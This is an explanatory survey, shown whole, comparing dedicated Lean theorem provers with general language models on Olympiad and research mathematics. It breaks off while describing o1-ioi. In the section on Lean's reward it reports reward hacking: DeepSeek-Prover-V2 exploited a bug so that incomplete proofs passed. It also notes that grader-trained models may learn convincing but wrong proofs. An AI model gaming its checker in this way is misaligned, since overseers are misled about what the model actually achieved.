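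The gains also varied by subject. With the full 500 TPU-days, AlphaProof solved 72.6% of the Olympiad problems in algebra and 75.7% in number theory, but 20.3% in combinatorics. The translator also performed worst on combinatorics, so poor practice material may partly explain the low score.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after freezing its training and settings. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind program, handled the geometry problem.

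Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof used its practice at disproof to try to rule them out, spending up to 10 minutes on each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1, 98% of those to problem 2 and 7% of those to problem 6.

AlphaProof then proved problems 1, 2 and 6, after training for two to three days on variants of each. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the proofs full marks under the official rules. With AlphaGeometry 2's solution, the total was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first time an AI system had reached silver-medal standard.

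Human contestants get nine hours for all six problems, so the result did not show that AlphaProof could match them under contest conditions. The help with translation probably mattered less, because in a side experiment DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalised problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved.

AlphaProof also relied on general models more than its description as an AlphaZero-style system suggests. A fine-tuned Gemini translated its practice problems, and other Gemini models guessed the answers and wrote most of the variants.

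### Inventing lemmas and definitions

Mathematicians often need a lemma that nobody has stated, and chess has no equivalent step. AlphaProof can introduce a lemma with a tactic, but this is among the hardest moves to find. The network has to write the right statement out of all possible ones, and the benefit may appear only many steps later. Variants of the problem helped by giving AlphaProof lemmas to practise on, but Gemini generated those variants.

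AlphaProof was not designed to develop new theories. Hubert and colleagues note that contest problems use a fixed library of known concepts, while research also involves extending that library. They call mathematical taste, the sense of which ideas are interesting, an open research question. The game does not reward taste, because proofs of equal length receive the same reward whether the theorem is dull or important.

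Provers trained on Mathlib can have trouble with definitions it doesn't contain, even when someone else supplies them. Srinivasan and Patawar formalised part of combinatorics on words (the study of patterns in strings of symbols), which Mathlib didn't cover. Existing dedicated provers proved between 1.1% and 8.9% of 90 theorems from that area, while a general model without extra tools proved 58.9%. AlphaProof wasn't in the comparison, but the human-written Lean proofs it was trained on also came from Mathlib.

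### What became of AlphaProof

Since the Olympiad, DeepMind has turned AlphaProof into a tool for general models. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro plans the proof. Gemini writes a *sketch*, a Lean file with some steps missing, and calls AlphaProof to fill the gaps. AlphaProof can return a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof is useful because it shows that the sketch relies on a false lemma.

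One example is a problem posed in 1996 and listed among those of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only those digits in base 4. The problem is to determine whether these sums make up a positive proportion of the whole numbers, in a certain technical sense. Gemini's answer was no, and it divided the proof into four goals. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the one that contained most of the difficulty. Gemini then restructured that goal around two new lemmas about powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, and AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

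Gemini supplied the lemmas that AlphaProof had trouble inventing. In failed attempts at other problems, though, it often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to.

The full system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran simpler systems on those nine. Gemini with only Lean's feedback solved all of them, though it cost more on the hardest ones, while AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none.

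The result for AlphaProof does not measure its full strength, because Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it without test-time reinforcement learning, the method that had solved the Olympiad problems. They preferred to use the computing power for Gemini, which suggests that DeepMind no longer considered AlphaProof's most powerful mode the best use of its money. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops".

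Parts of AlphaZero's method survive in Nexus at a higher level. The full system keeps a collection of sketches and chooses which to develop with a formula much like AlphaZero's:

$$\text{score} = q + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}}{v+1}$$

Here v is the number of times the system has chosen the sketch, and the sum is the total number of times it has chosen any of the leading sketches. The quality q comes from an Elo rating. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a cheaper general model, ranks sketches in groups of seven, and the system converts the rankings into ratings. So the search now chooses among whole plans rather than single steps, and a general model's rankings have replaced AlphaZero's trained estimate of the result.

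Tree search over individual steps also remains in use. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle combines Monte Carlo tree search and a fine-tuned prover with informal reasoning. Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems, as did Google's Gemini Deep Think, which worked entirely in ordinary language.

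General models have adopted AlphaZero's other main idea, learning from attempts that a program can check, and they no longer need AlphaProof to do well on the benchmarks where it once led. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model, with no task-specific training. The service proved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. AlphaProof was tested on 189 PutnamBench problems and solved 56.1% of them. If the current set still includes all 189, the service proved at least 187 of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DeepMind kept Lean proofs of the test problems out of AlphaProof's training, while a newer general model may have been trained on published solutions.

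DeepMind still uses the AlphaProof name, now for agents that work with Gemini. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code agents had written over three million lines of Lean. The proofs verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

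## How are dedicated theorem-proving models built, and what is the case for them?

AlphaProof searched for proofs one step at a time and was trained on about 80 million formal statements. Most later dedicated provers are general language models trained further, with Lean checking which of their attempts are correct. They differ mainly in how much of a proof the model writes before Lean checks it and in how they use failed attempts.

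### Expert iteration

The basic recipe is *expert iteration*, which Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trace to work by Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever in 2020. It repeats three steps:

1. The current model attempts the problems in a large collection that it hasn't solved yet.
2. Lean checks the attempts, and the developers keep the proofs it accepts.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on those proofs and go back to step 1.

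Each new model can solve some problems that the last one couldn't. But as with AlphaProof, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and these take up much of the computing. Most of the refinements below are ways to learn from these unsolved problems.

Training a model on its own successes can also make its attempts too similar. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, found that late in training their prover's pass@1 kept rising while its pass@32 fell. They fixed this by averaging the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, θ₀ and θ:

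$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With a suitable α, the averaged model is a little less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but its attempts vary more, so it is more likely to succeed at least once in 32 tries.

### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by breaking hard theorems into smaller claims. The company's general model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, planned each proof in prose and then wrote a Lean sketch in which every intermediate claim ended in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. General models were poor at finishing Lean proofs at the time, so a small prover with 7 billion weights tried to prove the claims. It took them in order and could assume the earlier ones when proving each one.

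DeepSeek used each piece as an easier practice problem for expert iteration. When the small prover had proved every piece of a theorem that it couldn't prove whole, DeepSeek also combined the complete proof with DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning, which produced only hundreds of examples. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on these examples and on proofs from expert iteration, so that one model could both plan and prove.

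DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 proofs of each theorem, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Training compared each reward with the average for that theorem and made the successful proofs more likely. If 8 of the 32 succeed, for example, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. If all 32 succeed or all fail, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them, so DeepSeek chose problems that were hard for the model but that it could solve. Early in training, DeepSeek also penalised proofs that left out claims from the plan.

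Kimina-Prover, another dedicated prover from 2025, was trained on examples made in the opposite order. Its developers started with complete formal proofs and had general models reconstruct the reasoning that might have led to them.

### One theorem, from plan to proof

Ren and colleagues print the finished model's full response to a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns whole numbers p, q and r, with 1 < p < q < r, for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The formal version includes the answers, (2, 4, 8) and (3, 5, 15), and the model must prove that there are no others.

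The model first writes a plan in prose. It calls the quotient k, so that

$$pqr - 1 = k\,(p-1)(q-1)(r-1)$$

Since p is at least 2, q at least 3 and r at least 4,

$$k < \frac{p}{p-1}\cdot\frac{q}{q-1}\cdot\frac{r}{r-1} \le 2\cdot\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{3} = 4$$

That leaves k = 1, 2 or 3. The first is impossible because it would require pq + pr + qr = p + q + r. When k = 2 and p = 3, the equation becomes (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11, so q = 5 and r = 15. When k = 3 and p = 2, it becomes (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5, so q = 4 and r = 8. The model rules out the other values of p.

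The plan contains mistakes. In the last case, the model first got the algebra wrong and concluded that there was no solution, which would have eliminated (2, 4, 8), but it then corrected itself. For k = 3 and p = 3, it gives a product as −47 instead of 20. The product has to be at least 72, so there is no solution with either value, and Lean does not check the plan's prose anyway.

Next comes the sketch, shown here with clearer names, a separate equation for each variable and the last line filled in:

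```
theorem olympiad_1992 (p q r : ℤ) (order : 1 < p ∧ p < q ∧ q < r)
    (divides : (p-1)*(q-1)*(r-1) ∣ p*q*r - 1) :
    (p = 2 ∧ q = 4 ∧ r = 8) ∨ (p = 3 ∧ q = 5 ∧ r = 15) := by
  have p_min : p ≥ 2 := by sorry
  have q_min : q ≥ 3 := by sorry
  have r_min : r ≥ 4 := by sorry
  have answer : (p = 2 ∧ q = 4 ∧ r = 8) ∨ (p = 3 ∧ q = 5 ∧ r = 15) := by sorry
  exact answer
```

The first three claims are trivial and the fourth is the theorem itself, so this sketch removes almost none of the difficulty. The model divides the problem into easier parts only in the final proof. Inside the fourth claim, it introduces k, proves that k lies between 1 and 3, and works through the cases, leaving most of the inequalities to Lean's automatic procedures.

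With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 671-billion-weight prover solved 49 PutnamBench problems when it planned in prose first and 16 when it wrote Lean straight away. The planned answers were much longer, about nine times as long on miniF2F, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

DeepSeek's original pairing of a general planner and a small prover solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, nearly matching the large dedicated model's 91.0%. DeepSeek used those problems in training, so the results are weak evidence of how well either system would do on new ones.

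### Repairing failed proofs

A failed proof may contain only one or two mistakes, and Lean reports where they are. Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 to use those reports. The model writes a whole proof, then rewrites it up to twice to fix the reported errors. During reinforcement learning, half of the tasks were to write a new proof and half were to correct a failed one.

With 32 attempts per problem, letting the model use error messages to repair its failed proofs raised the number of PutnamBench problems solved from 43 to 57. Performance dropped significantly when the model had to revise without those messages, so the gain didn't come only from extra tries. In another test, Lin and colleagues allowed five corrections and a longer context, and the model solved 92.7% of miniF2F with 32 attempts. That was slightly more than the 92.2% it had solved with 8,192 attempts and no repair.

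Failed proofs also supplied practice problems. A Lean command extracts the goals a failed proof left open, which are often easier than the original theorem. A general model, Qwen3-32B, wrote easier variants of unsolved problems and harder variants of solved ones.

Outsiders can't check the miniF2F proofs behind these scores. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, reports that the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs contain only the problem statements, each followed by `sorry`. But the model is public, so anyone can run it again.

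### Using Lean as a tool

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a prover that controls when it calls Lean during a proof attempt. It can also search Mathlib and run Python code. It submits lemmas one at a time and can reuse accepted ones without writing them again. Each attempt can include up to 28 tool calls and 64,000 tokens, and the prover receives a reward of +1 if Lean accepts the final theorem and −1 otherwise.

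The model's success rate on training problems rose from roughly 50% to nearly 90% over about 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The average attempt shrank from 28,000 tokens to 17,000 and from 15 tool calls to 10. The model also searched Mathlib less as it improved, and ByteDance concluded that the model had memorised some of what it used to look up.

The full system adds two more models. One, built from ByteDance's general model Doubao-Seed-1.6, writes a proof in prose. The other turns this proof into a Lean sketch, and it learned to do so from the reward

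$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N \ge 3,\; S_{\text{Lean}} \ge 0 \text{ and } S_{\text{prose}} \ge 0.7\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

N is the number of lemmas, and S_Lean is the result of Lean's check of the sketch's structure. S_prose is a language model's rating of the lemmas, and it drops to −1 if the model rates any of them as false. Lean can't check whether an unproved lemma is true or makes the problem easier, so this part of the training relies on the language model's ratings, which could be wrong.

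The prover alone solved 57 of 100 graduate-level algebra problems from FATE-H and 10 of 100 harder ones from FATE-X. The full system, with a larger budget, solved 80 from FATE-H and 33 from FATE-X.

### Tree search with an informal plan

*Aristotle* (Harmonic, 2025) describes a prover that keeps AlphaProof's step-by-step search and adds planning in prose. One language model, with over 200 billion weights in the largest version, proposes steps and estimates how promising each position is. It can reason in prose before each step and leave comments in the proof to read later. Harmonic had to make the model write comments at first, but the model later wrote them on its own because they helped it find proofs.

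Unlike AlphaProof, Aristotle learns its estimates partly from failure, including positions that it could not prove after a long search.

A separate process plans the proof by writing an informal version, dividing it into short lemmas, translating them into Lean and correcting any errors. The search then tries to prove the lemmas. If the theorem is still unproved, the process keeps the proved lemmas and generates new ones. For hard problems, Harmonic also retrains the model on its attempts at the problem and its lemmas. AlphaProof similarly trained on hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem, but Aristotle's training material comes from its own plans.

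In its informal proof for one 2025 Olympiad problem, Aristotle confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. It fixed the mistake while translating the argument into Lean and kept the main idea.

### Many agents

AxiomProver, built by the start-up Axiom, is a system of many cooperating agents, and much less is public about its design. In *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), Axiom presents the system's proofs of all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam Competition and promises a technical report, but does not explain how the agents divide the work.

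AxiomProver's proofs suggest great persistence. One problem about permutations can be solved in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver took 518 minutes and 2,054 lines of Lean. It also solved a number theory problem that nearly everyone at Axiom had failed to solve, using what the company calls "brute force". Axiom hasn't said which weights it trained or how, so outsiders can't tell how much of this success came from specialised training.

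### A specialist that writes prose

A specialised model can write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose instead of a formal language. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in late 2025, does this and grades its own proofs. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to score such proofs and list their faults, and another model to check whether the faults were real. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for both good proofs and accurate assessments of its own work, so admitting a mistake earned a higher reward than hiding it. The model can use those assessments to revise a proof before submitting it.

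DeepSeekMath-V2 had a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam Competition, according to *Seed-Prover 1.5*. But a language model graded its proofs during training, so it may have learned to write some proofs that are convincing but wrong.

### What the specialists start from

| System | Starting weights | What it writes before Lean checks it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model | A prose plan and a whole proof |
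| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Qwen3, a general model | A whole proof, then corrections |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Seed-Prover 1.0, an earlier dedicated prover | One lemma at a time |
| Aristotle | A pretrained language model | One or more tactics |

None of these systems learned mathematics from Lean alone, so a comparison between a dedicated prover and a general model is often a comparison between two general models, one of which had more training in Lean.

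### One task for the whole model

Much of the case for specialised models comes from companies that sell them. Physics Today (2026) lists Axiom, Harmonic and Math Inc. among the start-ups building tools to verify proofs, and notes that similar tools could later check AI-written code. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the logician Jeremy Avigad says that companies think the route to general intelligence is to combine machine learning's insights with the precision of mathematics. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that investors put $200 million into Axiom at a valuation of $1.6 billion.

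One argument for dedicated provers is that all of their weights can serve one task, because they don't need to write poetry or answer medical questions. Lin and colleagues offer evidence for this. With 32 attempts per problem, their 8-billion-weight prover solved 84.6% of miniF2F, while the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4%.

But both of those models are dedicated provers, so the result shows the value of a better recipe more than that of specialising. The small model had also learned from proofs that the large one wrote. Much of the capacity that seems spare is useful, since DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three times as many PutnamBench problems when it could reason in prose first.

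### A reward that is hard to fool

A grader who reads prose can miss a gap in a convincing argument, and a model trained to please that grader may learn to hide gaps. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, however well written it is. Harmonic calls this checking "a reliable and fast reward signal" that works across many areas of mathematics. ByteDance concedes that models had become rigorous in prose while formal proving required more resources and achieved less, but it still favours Lean because a model can practise in it on a huge scale with feedback that is always accurate.

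The feedback has not always been accurate. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reported that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs were invalid. The model had learned to exploit a bug that kept incomplete proofs from reaching Lean's kernel. Ren and colleagues had described a recurring trick in the smaller model's proofs as a newly discovered skill, but Rute pointed out that it could trigger the bug. In the same discussion, a researcher known as GasStationManager, who later co-led work on AxiomProver, wrote that with any model trained by reinforcement learning, "if the model finds an exploit through exploration, it will use it".

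The kernel has had bugs too. In July 2026 someone used one in an AI-assisted, supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeated arithmetic. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after it was reported, according to the post-mortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. That month Lean (2026) also fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers (2026) now host several independently written kernels, because disagreements between them can expose bugs that a single kernel would miss.

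Such failures seem to be rare. Yang and colleagues ran kernel-level checks on 635 released proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, and all of them passed. Wrong statements are a bigger problem. A rough automatic comparison of meaning suggested that 15.2% of the miniF2F test statements DeepSeek had proved did not match the original problems.

The reward from Lean's checker is still much harder to fool than a human or AI reader, but Lean is free, and general laboratories can use the same checker to train their own models. To keep an advantage, a specialist would have to use the reward better or devote a larger share of its computing to it.

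### Many cheap attempts

Small models cost less to run, and Lean can identify a correct proof among thousands of failed attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's largest version solved 61.9% of miniF2F problems with one attempt at each, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192.

The returns diminish quickly, however. Going from 32 attempts to 8,192 multiplied the work by 256 but gained 6.5 percentage points. Larger models can also benefit more from repeated attempts. The 7-billion-weight version trailed the largest one by 3.3 points with one attempt and by 6.9 with 8,192.

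On harder problems, extra attempts may not help. In ByteDance's tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 2 of the 100 problems in FATE-H and none in FATE-X, with 64 attempts at each problem. Seed-Prover 1.5 did far better by making longer attempts with tools and a plan. General models can also work this way, and some are small and cheap.

### No human referee

Harmonic prefers formal proofs mainly because checking a complicated prose proof can be "almost as challenging" as writing one. In 2025 the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to help prove a 42-year-old conjecture about an optimisation method. Ryu told Quanta Magazine that the model kept producing incorrect proofs with useful parts, so he had to check them himself. He spent about 12 hours over three days on a simplified version alone. In the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao calls AI without validation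 "too unreliable to be of use in any serious application".

That is a strong argument for Lean but a weaker one for dedicated provers, because a general model can also write its proof in Lean, or write it in prose and have another system translate it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

Formal proofs still need human readers, because mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true. Axiom's staff had to draw a diagram to follow AxiomProver's proof of a geometry problem. Ken Ono, a number theorist and Axiom's founding mathematician, told Axios that the company aims to publish human-readable proofs "paired with machine-checkable Lean formalizations".

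### Mathematics outside Mathlib

Dedicated provers may also depend too heavily on the definitions in their training data, and there is little formal mathematics outside Mathlib to train on. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 exercises from Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I*. The companion builds many concepts from its own definitions, which *TaoBench* gave to each model. It also translated every exercise into Mathlib's definitions, so the same mathematics appeared in two forms.

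Dedicated provers scored about 26 percentage points lower on average with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's. The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 fell the most, from 70.7% to 37.3%. Three general models also scored lower, by 13 to 23 points. The comparison is rough because the dedicated provers had 128 attempts per problem and the general models had 8.

General models can also adapt to new definitions without retraining. A general model's score on Srinivasan and Patawar's theorems about strings of symbols rose from 58.9% to 96.7% when it could look up definitions in a purpose-built library and work from a separate plan.

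A dedicated prover can also handle unfamiliar definitions. Harmonic gave Aristotle exercises from several chapters of the same textbook by Tao. Aristotle found counterexamples to four that were false as written and proved all the others. Harmonic reports that retraining Aristotle on its own attempts helps it with definitions it has rarely seen. But Aristotle's largest version has more than six times as many weights as any dedicated prover that Taylor and colleagues tested, so its size may have mattered as much as the retraining.

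## What is the case for general models?

Most dedicated provers are general models with extra training in Lean. The case for general models is that this training helps less than it seems to, or that the next general model soon performs just as well.

### Ideas from outside Lean

A hard proof often depends on a lemma nobody has stated, an analogy with another field or a result in an old paper. General models are trained on textbooks, papers and code, which contain far more of these results and analogies than Mathlib does. In AlphaProof Nexus, for example, Gemini proposed the lemmas that AlphaProof then proved. But a dedicated prover gets much of this knowledge from its starting weights, so the case for general models depends on whether training on Lean damages that knowledge.

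*FATE* (2025), which introduced the graduate algebra problems that ByteDance later used, provides some evidence for general models. It found that provers first work out an argument in prose and then translate it into Lean. At the first stage, a general model reflected on its own reasoning more effectively than a dedicated prover, which had learned patterns that made its reasoning worse despite its reinforcement learning.

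*Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) found that a 7-billion-weight version of Kimina-Prover did worse on ordinary mathematics problems than the model it started from. This is probably because the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, so training does nothing to maintain the quality of the prose. Because the starting model was also a mathematics specialist, the result shows that training on Lean can make a model worse at informal mathematics, but not that broad training makes it better.

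Dedicated provers can also lose flexibility. *Construction-Verification* (2026) found that these provers matched or beat general models on standard theorems but often failed at applied problems that required constructing a solution first. They tended to treat every request as a theorem to prove. The paper attributes this partly to a weaker ability to follow instructions.

Broad knowledge can mislead a model too. In *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (Scientific American, 2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl described asking chatbots about category theory. Every model wrongly applied a theory about ordinary categories to a certain infinite-dimensional kind. Riehl found their arguments mostly right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of research. General models have improved a great deal since then, but their analogies still need checking, which Lean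 does well.

### Does practice in other subjects improve mathematics?

General models are also trained on programming, science and logic. If those skills carry over to mathematics, this training improves a general model's mathematics too. Researchers have tested this by training a small model on one subject with reinforcement learning and measuring the change in its performance on the others.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a general model with 4 billion weights separately on each of four subjects, using 5,000 problems per subject. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

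| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Every subject improved mathematics, and logic did so almost as much as mathematics itself. Mathematics did much less for the other three.

These numbers probably exaggerate how much skill the model acquired. The science test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, yet the model started at around 10%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and part of the gain came from learning to give one. Yang and colleagues also suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics, which any kind of practice could bring out. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that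 reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, which are unlikely to teach a model much algebra, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

If practice mostly brings out existing knowledge, it should help less on hard problems. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern after training models with 7 and 32 billion weights on six subjects, with 3,000 problems from each. Practice in other subjects readily improved results on easier mathematics problems, but did much less for AIME, a difficult American contest. Training on all six subjects together worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone. The mixture included the same 3,000 mathematics problems plus 15,000 others, so adding other subjects did little harm but required more training.

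Their largest mixed model scored 34.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam, while Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model with the same starting weights, scored 47.5%. On a set of logic puzzles, the mixed model scored 45.2% and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5%. The two models had different training data, so Open-Reasoner-Zero's narrower focus on mathematics may not explain the whole gap on AIME.

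Transfer between mathematics and programming is also uneven. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took two models that could already reason at length and trained them on mathematics alone. The models' scores on a programming test rose from 37.6% to 44.4% and from 53.1% to 58.9%. Further training on programming alone changed their scores on the AIME mathematics test by at most one point. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when models learned to pick the best of several answers.

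Whether training in another subject improves a model's mathematics can depend on the model's starting point. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of one model on programming. The raw version's score on a standard mathematics test fell from 56.4% to 50.8%, while the version that had already learned to follow instructions rose from 69.0% to 72.0%. The raw model had learned to format its answers so rigidly that the grading program missed some of them. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), a science-trained model scored nearly as well on the 2026 AIME as a mathematics-trained one in one set of runs (57.4% against 58.4%), but only about half as well in another (19.1% against 39.9%).

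Experiments with equal training budgets also gave conflicting results. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model given 1,000 steps of mixed training with five specialists that were trained for 200 steps each and then merged into one model. Mixed training scored 4.15 points higher on average across nine benchmarks. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), merged specialists scored 54% on a mathematics test and a generalist scored 37%, though these models were a new type of network being trained to imitate an existing model. A company building a dedicated prover would spend its whole training budget on mathematics, which neither experiment did.

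A better argument for general models comes from how mathematical training affects a model's other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, one by imitating a larger model's solutions and the other by reinforcement learning.

| | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
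|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 AIME | 9.3% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Both copies became about equally good at mathematics, but only the copy trained by imitation got worse at the other two tasks. A developer can therefore train a general model heavily on mathematics without losing much ability at other tasks, which removes one reason to build a separate specialist. These experiments mostly used small models and graded final answers, so they are weaker evidence about proofs.

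### The Bitter Lesson

People often support general models by citing *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Methods that can use it then outperform those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

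One of Sutton's examples is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

In Sutton's essay, "general" describes the method, not the range of tasks, so the essay doesn't settle whether a general model should beat a dedicated prover. The scientist Michael Nielsen summarises the winning methods as "notably search and learning". AlphaZero and AlphaProof use both, though each AlphaZero network plays a single game. The 1997 chess machine was narrower still, with hardware and software made for chess. Sutton's argument implies that provers like AlphaProof will beat programs built from hand-written proof strategies. It could also count against a general model that depends on an elaborate, hand-designed scaffold.

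The essay is more useful for asking which kind of system can make use of more computing power. Lean lets a prover practise with almost no human help, but AlphaProof nearly ran out of problems. A general model can also learn from prose, code and science, which offer much more material but less exact feedback.

### Gold in ordinary prose

The best-known precedent in mathematics is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. General models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, a year after the specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver standard.

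Google's entry was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions in parallel before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in prose within the 4.5-hour time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. Unlike AlphaProof, Gemini needed neither a hand translation of the problems nor days of computing.

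OpenAI didn't enter officially. Its researcher Alexander Wei, in an announcement quoted by Simon Willison, said it tested an experimental model in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Both companies' models solved five of the six problems. On the sixth, a combinatorics problem, OpenAI's model used a lot of computing and then returned "no answer" instead of a false proof.

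General models had caught up with formal systems but not overtaken them. Riehl notes that Harmonic also posted proofs of five problems that year, and ByteDance solved four. Their systems took days, but Lean had checked the proofs.

It is also unclear how general the two winning models were. None of the general models available to the public scored more than 13 points on the same problems, and a bronze medal required 19, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*. Something beyond ordinary general training must account for the 22-point gap between those models and the winners. Luong and Lockhart give several possible explanations besides the parallel exploration. Google trained this version of Gemini further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it access to a selection of good solutions, and added tips on Olympiad problems to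 its instructions. Although the model wrote ordinary prose, Google had partly specialised both its weights and the material it was given.

OpenAI's researchers make a stronger claim to generality. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Noam Brown says the methods for thinking longer, working in parallel and learning from answers that are hard to check were all general-purpose. But a general method can be trained narrowly, as AlphaZero's was. Brown gave few details of the techniques, and the researchers didn't say how much mathematics the model had practised. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers couldn't verify the methods, the amount of computing or whether humans had helped.

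There is some evidence of real breadth. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that two months later, an advanced version of the same Gemini system reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest. But Brown said in the same interview that narrow AI can "far surpass general purpose AI in certain domains" and that general models could work well alongside formal tools.

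### A specialist and its successor

Programming offers a closer comparison because OpenAI built both the specialist and the general model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of the general model o1 built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then added a hand-built strategy for choosing which solutions to submit.

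Contestants had ten hours for six problems, worth 600 points in total, and could submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each problem consists of subtasks, and a contestant keeps the best score on each. For every subtask, o1-ioi did the following:

1. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs, and a set of test inputs to try them on.
2. It grouped together programs that gave identical outputs on all the inputs.
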